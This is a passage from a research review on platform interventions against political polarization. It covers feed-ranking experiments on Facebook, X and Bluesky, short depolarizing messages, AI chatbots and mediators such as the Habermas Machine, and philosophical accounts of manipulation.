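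This makes notes more convincing as an addition to professionals' work than as a replacement for it. In *A first look at Meta's Community Notes* (2025), Mantzarlis called Meta's decision craven but also thought crowdsourced labels could multiply the work of professionals and make moderation more legitimate. The Oversight Board considers notes inadequate as the only remedy for harmful misinformation, according to Full Fact's *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution*.

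The Latin American test could provide the comparison between Community Notes and fact-checking that the United States never had. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) reports that fact-checking will continue there during the test and that the public will not see any notes. Meta could therefore record which of the posts debunked by fact-checkers would also have received a note, and how many hours earlier or later. Meta has not said what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.

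## Field experiments on changed feeds and how to read them

A note adds information to a post, but a new ranking changes which posts people see. To learn whether that affects how people feel about each other, researchers give some people a new feed, leave others on the old one and survey both groups. Some teams have found a small fall in affective polarization and others have found no change. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the teams changed and whose feeds they changed.

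### Ways to test a new feed

Working with the platform gives outside researchers the most reach, because the platform can change the feed in its own app, on phones and computers, for as many users as it likes. But they then depend on a company with an interest in the result, and they may not control how its algorithm works.

Researchers can reorder feeds without the platform's agreement by asking participants to install a browser extension, a small program that intercepts posts from the platform, sends them to the researchers' server and displays them in a new order. These extensions work only on computers, but most people do most of their scrolling on phones. Sending posts through the server also slows the feed down. If only the new feed were slow, people might use it less for that reason alone, so Stray and colleagues slowed the control group's feed by the same amount.

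Bluesky lets anyone build a feed, and users can make it their default. Researchers can therefore write the whole algorithm themselves, but the platform is smaller and its users lean left.

A laboratory test is cheaper than a field experiment. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes one in which 1,000 Americans stated their beliefs on six topics, read a feed of three posts and stated their beliefs again. Engagement-based ranking tailored to each person's political side produced the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, although people found its posts more insightful. Bridging-based ranking brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases. The experiment shows that the choice of posts can affect people's beliefs, but reading three posts by strangers is very different from using X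 for months. It also measured agreement, which most advocates of bridging don't want as a goal.

The length of a test affects what it can find. A change seen after a week may be a reaction to novelty, and a week may be too short to change feelings that people have held for decades.

These experiments need large samples because people differ so much in how they feel about the parties. In Stray and colleagues' data, the gap between the two thermometer ratings averaged 40 points, with a standard deviation of 35. To reliably detect a change of 1.5 points from a single survey, researchers would need nearly 9,000 people in each group. Surveying the same people before and after reduces that number considerably, but a few hundred per group would still be too few.

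### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on experiments that changed the feeds of consenting users. Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one in one experiment and removed most reshared posts in another. Nyhan and colleagues ranked posts from like-minded sources lower.

The changes clearly affected what people saw. People given the chronological feed saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less. Removing reshares reduced the amount of political news in people's feeds. But the researchers reported in 2023 that none of the three changes had a detectable effect on affective polarization or other political attitudes.

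These three changes, made to individual users' feeds for a few months, did not noticeably alter their attitudes. This result does not establish that feed algorithms have little to do with polarization, because none of the changes targeted hostile posts directly and the participants had already been using Meta's algorithms. A later experiment on X suggests that this prior use matters.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

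In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without X's help. They recruited American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Among the 4,965 people who finished, the experiment tested switching the algorithm off for the 3,759 who had been using it beforehand, and switching it on for the other 1,206, who had been using the chronological feed.

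Switching on the algorithm moved opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift.

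Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change opinions on any of the same measures, although this part of the experiment had three times as many participants.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this result. X's algorithm showed people 27% more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched the algorithm on started following more accounts run by conservative activists. By the end of the experiment, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

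Suppose Ana has always used the chronological feed and follows no activists. She switches the algorithm on and follows ten activists it shows her. Ben has used the algorithm for years and found and followed the same ten activists through it. If he switches it off, he still sees their posts. An experiment that compares Ben's old and new feeds will therefore miss any effect the algorithm had on him by leading him to follow those accounts.

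The Meta users who were switched to a chronological feed in 2020 had already used the algorithmic one, and they could still see posts from any accounts it had led them to follow. The null result therefore doesn't show that Meta's algorithm had never influenced anyone's politics. In a 2018 experiment, quitting Facebook altogether did reduce political polarization, possibly because people who quit also stopped seeing the accounts they followed.

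But the asymmetry gives us a reason to doubt only the Meta experiments' null results on political opinions, and little reason to doubt those on affective polarization, the dislike between political opponents. Gauthier and colleagues measured affective polarization too, and found no change in it when people switched the algorithm on or off. Their combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization moved by less than 0.01 SD in both cases.

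Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from the rest. They were older, better educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the sample to remove these differences did not change the results, but the researchers could not rule out differences they hadn't measured, such as a stronger desire for control. Facebook's algorithm in 2020 also may not have introduced people to the same kinds of accounts as X's did in 2023.

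Removing an algorithm doesn't undo its effects, so a feed designed to reduce hostility has to deal with posts from accounts people already follow.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted hostile posts in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, an earlier version of the reranking paper that *Science* published in 2025. A language model checked each political post on X for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as polarizing and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

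The researchers ran two experiments in July and August 2024, with 1,256 people in total. For the first three days, they left everyone's feed unchanged. For the next seven, a browser extension moved polarizing posts far down the feed for some participants in one experiment and added more of them for some participants in the other. The rest kept their normal feeds. Seeing 91% fewer polarizing posts made people rate the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on the thermometer, and seeing 23% more made them rate it 2.5 degrees colder.

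The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. When the researchers asked people about their emotions while they were scrolling, those shown fewer polarizing posts were about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad, out of 100. These differences had disappeared by the final survey, so the change in mood was probably brief. There was no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, although likes and reposts were somewhat lower on the calmer feed, which a platform would want to avoid. People liked 4.2% of posts on the calmer feed and 5.0% on the normal one.

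Participants probably weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since 74% noticed no effect on their experience of X. But the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% interval for the warmer ratings runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so an effect much smaller than 2 degrees would not have been statistically significant. Experiments that can detect only large effects tend to overestimate the effects they find. The best reason to believe the effect is real is that the two experiments had separate control groups and gave opposite results, as the theory predicts.

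### Three feeds on Bluesky

The Bluesky experiment, led by William Brady, compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and Northwestern's redesigned feed, which the researchers called "diversified extremity". The redesigned feed penalised anyone who posted more than five times in a day, roughly the most active 1% of users.

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed raised moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57%. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one in both periods.

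Designers have to measure what a feed does, because it may not do what they intended. The diversified feed was supposed to promote constructive posts, but it showed fewer of them than the engagement-based feed. In their replies to the referees of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the researchers gave two reasons. About a tenth of the posts classified as constructive also expressed moral outrage, and the engagement-based feed favoured these. The diversified feed also penalised frequent posting, which lowered the ranking of some people who wrote many thoughtful posts.

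People with the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party than people with the chronological feed did. They also misjudged what others thought of toxic posts, though the two university accounts differ on how. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying they underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. Kellogg Insight says they overestimated this, perhaps because they saw so many people objecting to the posts. Kellogg Insight's version fits better with Northwestern's remark that the researchers had not expected the direction of the error.

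A referee summarised the results as showing that the chronological feed reduced people's own animosity towards the other party, compared with the engagement-based feed. This seems to contradict the Meta result, possibly because participants in the two experiments were used to different feeds. According to the supplement to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Bluesky gives new users a chronological feed by default, so the engagement-based feed may have been the new one for many participants, as it was for Ana. The finding still needs repeating, because the researchers treated people's own animosity as an exploratory outcome and referees had warned that the sample was too small to measure it well.

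After the election, people enjoyed Bluesky more with the diversified feed than with the engagement-based one. This is encouraging, but the researchers built both feeds themselves. Meta and X have spent years refining their algorithms to keep people interested, so their feeds are harder to beat than the researchers' engagement-based feed.

The feeds made no detectable difference to what participants liked, shared or posted. People engaged with this kind of content so rarely that the experiment could rule out only very large changes, such as a doubling or more. Missing answers add some uncertainty. The researchers excluded 359 people who had skipped too many surveys and 166 who had used Bluesky too little. They filled the remaining gaps with the average answer for each person's group, which tends to make differences look more certain than they are. The main results held when they relaxed the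 exclusion rules.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The most ambitious test so far is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, in which Stray and colleagues tried five rankings, three of them proposed by outside teams in a competition. Each of the 9,386 participants either had one of these rankings applied across Facebook, Reddit and X or was in a control group.

Recruitment was difficult because participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use in Chrome on a computer and be willing to install an extension. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, and the researchers spent over $400,000, mostly on finding participants. Everyone kept their normal feed for about the first two weeks. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, but the final survey took place in mid-January, when most participants had been on their new feeds for three to four months.

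Averaged over all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD on an index that combined the thermometer gap with a question about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. The thermometer gap alone fell by 1.5 points. The table gives the results for each ranking, with an asterisk marking those that are statistically significant at the 5% level. "Experience" combines four questions, such as whether people had recently learned something useful on a platform or seen something bad for the world.

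| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
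| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Add News reduced polarization the most. In an earlier experiment with a similar effect, Levy (2021) asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side, which reduced the thermometer gap by about 1 point. Oddly, people who got Add News didn't know more about the news afterwards. They also reported worse experiences, which Stray and colleagues suggest is because news is often depressing. Challenging Stereotypes had a similar effect on experience, perhaps because people missed the posts it removed.

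The ranking that rewarded constructive posts and penalised hostile ones did almost as well on polarization without significantly worsening people's experiences. It was also the only ranking that significantly increased social trust by itself. It would be the natural choice if a platform had to pick one of the five today, although the experiment was too small to show that any ranking works better than another.

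Diverse Approval had the smallest effect on polarization, even though approval from both sides is the most common signal for bridging. But this version relied on a language model's guesses about what Democrats and Republicans would like, so the result is weak evidence of how a ranking based on real approval would perform.

The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. The 95% interval for the effect on support for violence runs from a fall of about 0.015 SD to a rise of 0.055 SD, so the five rankings together are unlikely to have reduced that support by more than a trivial amount.

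### How large an effect of 1.5 points is

Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades. The rankings reduced it by 1.5 points, which Stray and colleagues say reversed about two and a half years of the increase. That is about a sixteenth of the 24-point rise over the four decades.

The comparison with years makes the effect sound larger than it would feel. The average gap in the control group was about 40 points. Someone whose gap falls from 40 to 38.5 still greatly prefers their own party and probably wouldn't notice the difference. The same average change of 1.5 points could also come from one person in ten moving by 15 points while everyone else stayed the same.

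Which rating moved also matters. In the index, about half of the fall came from people feeling warmer towards the other party and half from feeling cooler towards their own. If the thermometer ratings split the same way, the other party's rating rose by only about 0.7 points, a third of the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found for that rating alone. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray's own account of the project, presents the 1.5 and the 2.1 as if they were comparable, although the 1.5 combines changes in both ratings.

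Single conversations, videos and quizzes reduce the gap by an average of 5.4 points, but those effects wear off. A platform can keep a ranking in place indefinitely and apply it to all its users. Stray argues that this makes the effect permanent and potentially compounding. Permanence is plausible, since the novelty of a new feed should wear off within three or four months. There is no evidence yet that the effect compounds, and Piccardi and colleagues found a larger change after seven days than Stray and colleagues did after several months, although with different rankings. Nobody has shown what happens when people go back to their old feeds.

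### How far to trust the result

Stray and colleagues had only about 1,300 to 1,450 people on each ranking, so they planned from the start to pool the results from all five. The pooled result shows whether experts can design feeds that reduce polarization on average. But a platform has to pick one ranking, and it can't learn from the pooled result whether that particular ranking works.

All five estimates for polarization were negative, which the researchers take as a sign that many kinds of ranking might help. But they compared all five rankings with the same control group. If that group became a little more polarized for unrelated reasons, all five rankings would appear to reduce polarization. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five separate experiments would be.

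The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance. Even if none of them had really changed, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the 5% test, assuming the outcomes were independent. From the published figures, a fall in polarization at least as large as the one they found would occur by chance about 2% of the time. That passes the usual test, but not a strict correction for ten outcomes, which would require 0.5%. The worsening of people's experiences passes the stricter test, so the evidence for this drawback is stronger than the evidence for the benefit. In the researchers' favour, they had named polarization as an outcome beforehand, and four of the five rankings were designed to reduce it.

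The thermometer result is weaker than the index result. By itself, the 1.5-point fall is not quite statistically significant at the 5% level, and its 95% interval runs from a 3-point fall to roughly no change.

The figures for time spent need a different correction. The published changes for all five rankings together match those for the two Perspective-based rankings alone to within a thousandth of a minute. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because the other three rankings had quite different effects. The analysis may have left out the rankings that started a month later. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives −0.29 minutes a day on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The pattern is the same, but the increase on X is less than half the published figure.

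Stray and colleagues are right that polarization can fall without a large loss of engagement, but the title of Stray's account goes a little too far, since people did spend less time on two of the three platforms. On their computers, people in the experiment spent only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X, so a change of 0.3 minutes is not trivial to a company that sells advertising.

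Many participants also dropped out, with only 3,739 people, about 40% of the sample, answering the last survey and 53% answering at least one of the two follow-ups. People dropped out at about the same rate whichever feed they had, which makes it less likely that polarization only appeared to fall because angry users quit the new feeds. But we don't know how the rankings affected those who left. The sample was also unusual, since about 62% were Democrats or leaned that way and all of them were willing to let researchers change their feeds in exchange for money.

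Jigsaw paid for part of the experiment, including part of the cost of the two rankings that used its classifiers, and two of the authors work there. Two rankings significantly reduced polarization, and one of them used Jigsaw's classifiers. This possible conflict of interest is less worrying because the researchers registered their plans publicly and people from outside Jigsaw analysed the data. Add News also did just as well without Jigsaw's classifiers, and the other ranking that used them produced no significant fall.

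### What might happen if everyone's feed changed

Every experiment described here changed the feeds of a small number of people scattered across a platform. This design can show how a person reacts to different posts, but not how a platform would change if everyone had the new feed.

Suppose a senator's insult to the other party normally gets a million views, and 100 of them come from people in an experiment. If the new ranking halves the chance that those participants see it, she loses 50 views and has no reason to change what she writes. If the platform adopts the ranking for everyone, she loses half a million views, a drop her staff will notice.

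Stray and colleagues give three reasons to expect a larger effect from full deployment. First, the platform could also change the feed on phones. If a participant did half of their scrolling on a computer, and the effect grows in proportion to use, changing the phone feed too would double the effect to about 3 points. Second, they cite evidence that less polarized people share less polarizing material, so each person's calmer feed would make their friends' feeds slightly calmer. Third, they hope that politicians and journalists would adapt what they write, and there is some evidence that publishers have adapted to ranking changes before.

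These arguments are reasonable, but the experiment didn't test them, and full deployment could also weaken the effect. Writers might game the classifiers. Some users might move to a platform with angrier content, especially if the new feed made their experience worse, as two of the five rankings did. The users who left would probably be among the most hostile, so the platform's figures would improve even if the country had not changed.

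A platform could test how local politicians and news outlets respond to a changed feed by changing it for whole communities at a time, such as every user in a randomly chosen set of cities. This would reach most of the audience of a mayor or a local newspaper, but much less of a senator's national audience. Researchers would have a few dozen cities to compare instead of thousands of individuals, so they could detect only fairly large effects. They would also need the platform's cooperation, because no browser extension can reach everyone in a city.

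Members of Stray's team are now working on GreenEarth, a project to build open-source ranking tools for Bluesky and related apps. These feeds would not be restricted to computers, and people could use them for as long as they like. But people who choose a calmer feed may already be less hostile than those who don't, so to measure its effect, the team would have to randomly assign some volunteers to the new feed and ask the others to wait.

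## Depolarizing messages and AI mediators outside the feed

A short video can reduce people's dislike of each other within minutes, and by more than changing a feed does. AI can now help with conversations that used to need a trained mediator. But the effects of videos and other messages fade quickly, and researchers have mostly tested the AI tools in short online sessions.

### Twenty-five short treatments

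The Strengthening Democracy Challenge tested all its messages at once with the same questions, which makes them easy to compare. Voelkel and colleagues received 252 ideas from 419 people in 17 countries through an open call. They chose 25 with the help of 29 experts, then randomly assigned each participant to one of these or to a control group and measured attitudes straight afterwards.

Twenty-three of the 25 treatments reduced partisan animosity, and the average fall overall was 5.0 points out of 100. The largest fall, 10.5 points, came from a brewery's commercial. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes the commercial, in which three pairs of strangers build a bar together and then learn that they disagree about subjects such as climate change or feminism. They can leave or talk it over with a beer, and all three pairs stay. An appeal to a shared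 American identity reduced animosity by 9.2 points. Showing people how much the parties agree on policy reduced it by 3.4 points, and telling them that their own party would dominate politics had no effect.

Far fewer treatments improved the other two main outcomes. Six reduced support for undemocratic practices and five reduced support for partisan violence. One treatment lowered animosity but raised support for violence. The largest fall in support for violence, only 2.8 points, came from a video of Democrats and Republicans learning that the other side was less extreme, and dehumanized them less, than they had thought. An advertisement in which both candidates for governor of Utah promised to accept the election result lowered support for undemocratic practices and for violence by about 2 points each.

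About two weeks later, the researchers surveyed 8,644 people again to see whether the effects of ten of the strongest treatments had lasted. Six treatments still significantly reduced animosity, but on average only 32% of the original effect remained. For support for undemocratic practices, 7% remained. For support for violence, 53% remained, but the original effects were so small that this percentage means little. The researchers retested ten effects on undemocratic practices and violence, and only one was still significant.

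### Whether repetition helps

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The average effect was 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, close to the Challenge's 5.0, and it faded within two weeks. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), three-quarters of the effect was gone after one week.

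The researchers then tested larger doses. In an experiment with 3,500 people, some received several treatments in one sitting, and in another with over 5,000, some received repeated treatments over time. Neither approach made the effect substantially larger or longer-lasting. Holliday and colleagues conclude that such treatments can't reduce conflict across a society by themselves, because people return to a political and media system that rewards hostility. They recommend changing politicians' behaviour and the incentives behind it. Feed ranking is one of those incentives, and Voelkel and colleagues also suggest using feeds to repeat a treatment.

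Hall, Solomon and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about repetition. In *Durably reducing partisan animosity through multiple scalable treatments*, they gave people three brief treatments over a week and found that animosity was still lower at least a month later. Participants also felt better about a supporter of the other party whom they knew and had named beforehand. The two results may be compatible, since Holliday and colleagues tested whether several treatments work better than one, while Hall and colleagues tested whether a set of three has a lasting effect. The choice of treatments may matter too. An organisation planning such a campaign could give some people one treatment and others three, then survey everyone after a month.

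### Comparing a message with a feed

The 5.4 points from messages aren't directly comparable with the 1.5 points that Stray and colleagues achieved by changing feeds. The 5.4 points are the change in feelings towards the other party alone, while the 1.5 points are the change in the gap between the two parties' ratings. Greater warmth towards the other party may account for only about 0.7 of those 1.5 points.

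Researchers usually measure a message's effect in a survey, within minutes of asking participants to concentrate on it. Some participants may guess the purpose of a heart-warming film and answer accordingly. Stray and colleagues, by contrast, measured the feed's effect after months of ordinary scrolling, while the new ranking was still running.

We can roughly compare a message with a feed change by adding up the extra warmth each produces over time. Suppose a message makes people 5.4 points warmer, and the effect falls steadily to a quarter of that after one week and to zero after two. The total is about 4 point-weeks, equivalent to 4 points of extra warmth for one week. A feed that keeps people 0.7 points warmer for a year produces about 36 point-weeks, so a platform would need nine such messages a year to match it, and people would have to watch them all. This assumes that the feed's effect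 lasts a year and that the ninth message works as well as the first, and nobody has shown either.

A message is the better choice when only the next few days matter. Just before a tense election, for example, a platform could show users how few of their opponents support undemocratic actions.

### Talking to an AI that plays the other side

Holliday and colleagues consider genuine dialogue the most effective tool, but hard to provide on a large scale. In *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, British voters who had such a discussion felt 1.19 points more sympathetic to the other side on an 11-point scale than people still waiting for their discussion. The effect was smaller when the partners disagreed.

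Many people would rather avoid talking with political opponents. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) measured this reluctance by offering American partisans the alternative of thinking about their own death. Participants found three minutes of talking about immigration with a human opponent as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.1 minutes when an AI chatbot played the opponent.

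In an experiment with 1,104 Democrats, five minutes with a chatbot playing a Republican raised warmth towards Republicans by 9.8 points, compared with a chat about cats and dogs. A week later the difference was 1.0 point and no longer statistically significant. In another experiment, 67% of people who had just talked to the chatbot chose a real conversation with an opponent over the death exercise, compared with 61% of the control group. So a chatbot may be most useful as preparation immediately before a human conversation.

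The chatbots exaggerated both parties' views. On a five-point scale of support for green products, real Republicans averaged 3.7 and the Republican chatbot 3.1. Democrats had guessed lower than 3.1, so the chatbot still moved them closer to the truth. Republicans' guesses about Democrats also improved slightly, although the Democratic chatbot was further from the truth than their average initial guess. This part of the research had no control group, which makes the improvement hard to explain. Designers should check a chatbot's answers against survey data before using it to represent the views of millions of people.

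Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, separately varied a chatbot's party and its policy position in conversations with 1,983 American adults. The conversations reduced polarization when the chatbot shared the participant's party but disagreed on policy, or belonged to the opposing party but agreed. They reduced polarization over policy as well as partisan dislike, so a designer who wants to leave people's policy views alone would need to check whether those views shift.

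### Suggesting more respectful wording

AI can also help two people who are already arguing. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an October 2022 experiment with 1,574 participants, which paired supporters of stricter US gun laws with opponents. In some pairs, the language model GPT-3 offered one person three ways to reword their message on every other turn. One version restated the partner's point, another acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and the third was more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original.

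Participants accepted two-thirds of the suggestions. The paper reports 1,798 acceptances but elsewhere counts 899 replaced messages, exactly half as many, so the totals may count each message twice, which wouldn't change the two-thirds figure.

Most of the benefit went to the partner. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 points higher out of 100 than people in ordinary chats did, and were 2.5 points more willing to respect their opponents in general. The effect on respect rose to about 6 points in chats long enough for all four planned suggestions, but only 44% of participants had chats that long. The researchers compared these chats with equally long ordinary ones, which is fair as long as the suggestions did not affect who stayed.

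The suggestions didn't change views on gun laws any more than ordinary conversation did, which suits the aim of making conflict less bitter without settling it. The researchers found no remaining effect nearly three months later. Fading would matter less than it does for a video if a messaging app offered the tool in every argument and people kept accepting its suggestions. Its developers would also have to decide whether to tell conversation partners, who might feel less understood if they knew software had supplied the words.

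### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine looks for a statement that a whole group can endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on British residents, usually in groups of five.

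1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings.
4. The group members rank the leading drafts themselves, and the winner goes back to them for written criticism.
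5. The machine uses the criticism to write new drafts, and the members rank those too. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Each question takes about 15 minutes. Participants never talk to each other.

In 75 groups, the researchers compared the machine's statements with those written by a participant who had some training as a mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than an experienced mediator.

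The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue. Using the machine increased this gap by about 8 points. In a group of five split three to two, one person joining the majority raises the gap from 20 to 60 points, so an 8-point increase is like one person doing so in every fifth discussion. Agreement did not change when participants only read each other's opinions, but it did increase when a human mediator's statement won, so the process may matter more than the AI.

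These results concern disagreement over policy rather than dislike. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that people who never meet miss much of the trust and empathy that can grow face to face. The Habermas Machine may therefore suit a town drafting rules for a police oversight board better than one trying to get its residents to like each other more.

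### Whether the mediator flattens minority views

A fair vote count doesn't by itself protect a minority. Suppose a group of five ranks three drafts on the voting age.

| Draft | Three supporters of a lower age | Two opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Lower it to 16 | 1st | 3rd |
| Try it in local elections first | 2nd | 2nd |
| Keep it at 18 | 3rd | 1st |

The first draft beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins under the Schulze method, the voting rule that Tessler and colleagues give as an example in their 2026 paper. A rule that considered only the least satisfied person would choose the local trial. Designers can change the rule, but then they must decide how much extra weight a minority deserves.

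In practice, minorities influenced the statements more than this example might suggest. They made up 29% of their groups on average, and the researchers estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Criticism from the minority seems to have caused the increase. Still, participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

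The weights come from software that scores each text by how much it agrees or disagrees with a proposal. A statement can have the right score and still leave out the minority's main reason. Outside raters found no significant difference between the machine's and the human mediators' statements in whether they included the minority's view.

Larger groups may be harder to represent. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that every language model tested represented minority opinions less well than the rest when summarising 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Tessler and colleagues also warn that seeking everyone's endorsement in a large group could produce bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table and then combining the results in stages. But if a tenth of the people belong to a minority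 and the tables are evenly mixed, each table will have only one minority member. Organisers could let minority members meet separately first and bring their own statement to the later stages.

### Whether the mediator steers the group

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Opinions shifted in a consistent direction across groups on five of the nine questions. For example, support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers see this pattern as a sign of real deliberation, but a biased mediator could also produce it.

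To check for steering, the researchers tested whether groups whose statements leaned further towards a position also moved further towards it, and found no significant link. This is some evidence against steering, but the test compares groups with each other, so it could miss a push that every group received equally. A stronger test would give some groups a different AI model or a human mediator for the same questions.

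The mediator's goal can also steer deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of where they still disagree. A designer could make this explicit by requiring every statement to list the remaining disagreements.

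AI can also push people towards agreement when it facilitates a live discussion. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports that AI facilitation of a whole group produced 59% more consensus-building messages and multiplied the odds of a unanimous vote by 4.75. That would raise a 30% chance of unanimity to about 67%. More agreement is an improvement only if the group's decisions are also better.

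### People who would rather not take part

Mediation takes time because participants have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This could make it easier to include many opinions, but people who stay out of the discussion have less chance to understand each other or change their minds.

Using AI may also discourage some people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI, especially if they were sceptical of the technology. If those sceptics stay away, even a fair algorithm will leave out their views. A town could offer a separate session on the same question with a human mediator and publish the statements from both sessions, so residents can see where they differ.

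## Telling curation from manipulation

Residents who use an AI mediator know they are doing so. Readers of a reordered feed may not notice any change. Most of Piccardi and colleagues' participants didn't, though they had agreed to join a study. If a platform reordered everyone's feed, critics would call it manipulation, but the platform would call it curation because somebody has to choose the order of posts.

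In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein recommends separating three questions: what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might still be justified. If a platform accused of manipulation responds that hostility has fallen, it has addressed only the third question.

### Four accounts of manipulation

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator deliberately steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, without the person knowing or being able to find out easily. The weakness may be common, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or personal, such as a particular fear. Susser and colleagues don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, because shoppers can see it and it helps them think. A cafeteria that puts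 healthy food at eye level plausibly does manipulate its customers, since it relies on them not noticing why they chose that food.

Susser and colleagues hold that even well-intentioned manipulation does some harm, although a large enough benefit can justify it. They imagine someone who has fought a bad habit all their life and one day finds it gone. The person would be glad, but also confused and suspicious. A user whose dislike of the opposing political party faded for no reason they could name would be in a similar position.

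In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016) counts influence as manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Influence can meet this definition without being secret. In an interview, the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he called manipulation a form of trickery that fails to respect that capacity. He demonstrated by openly telling the interviewer how sad he would be, with two children and two dogs, if people disliked the book he had worked on for 15 years.

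The word "sufficiently" is hard for a feed designer to apply. Hardly anyone reflects on why one post appears above another, so on a strict reading every feed would be manipulative, including a chronological one. It makes more sense to judge a feed by what it gives people to think about.

According to the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to cause a mistake. On his view, a person's beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and a manipulator tries to make one of them fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short when someone dwells on something that matters little to the choice at hand, which is much of what critics dislike about engagement-based feeds. In 2025, Noggle extended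 the theory to pressure, such as nagging, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their better judgement.

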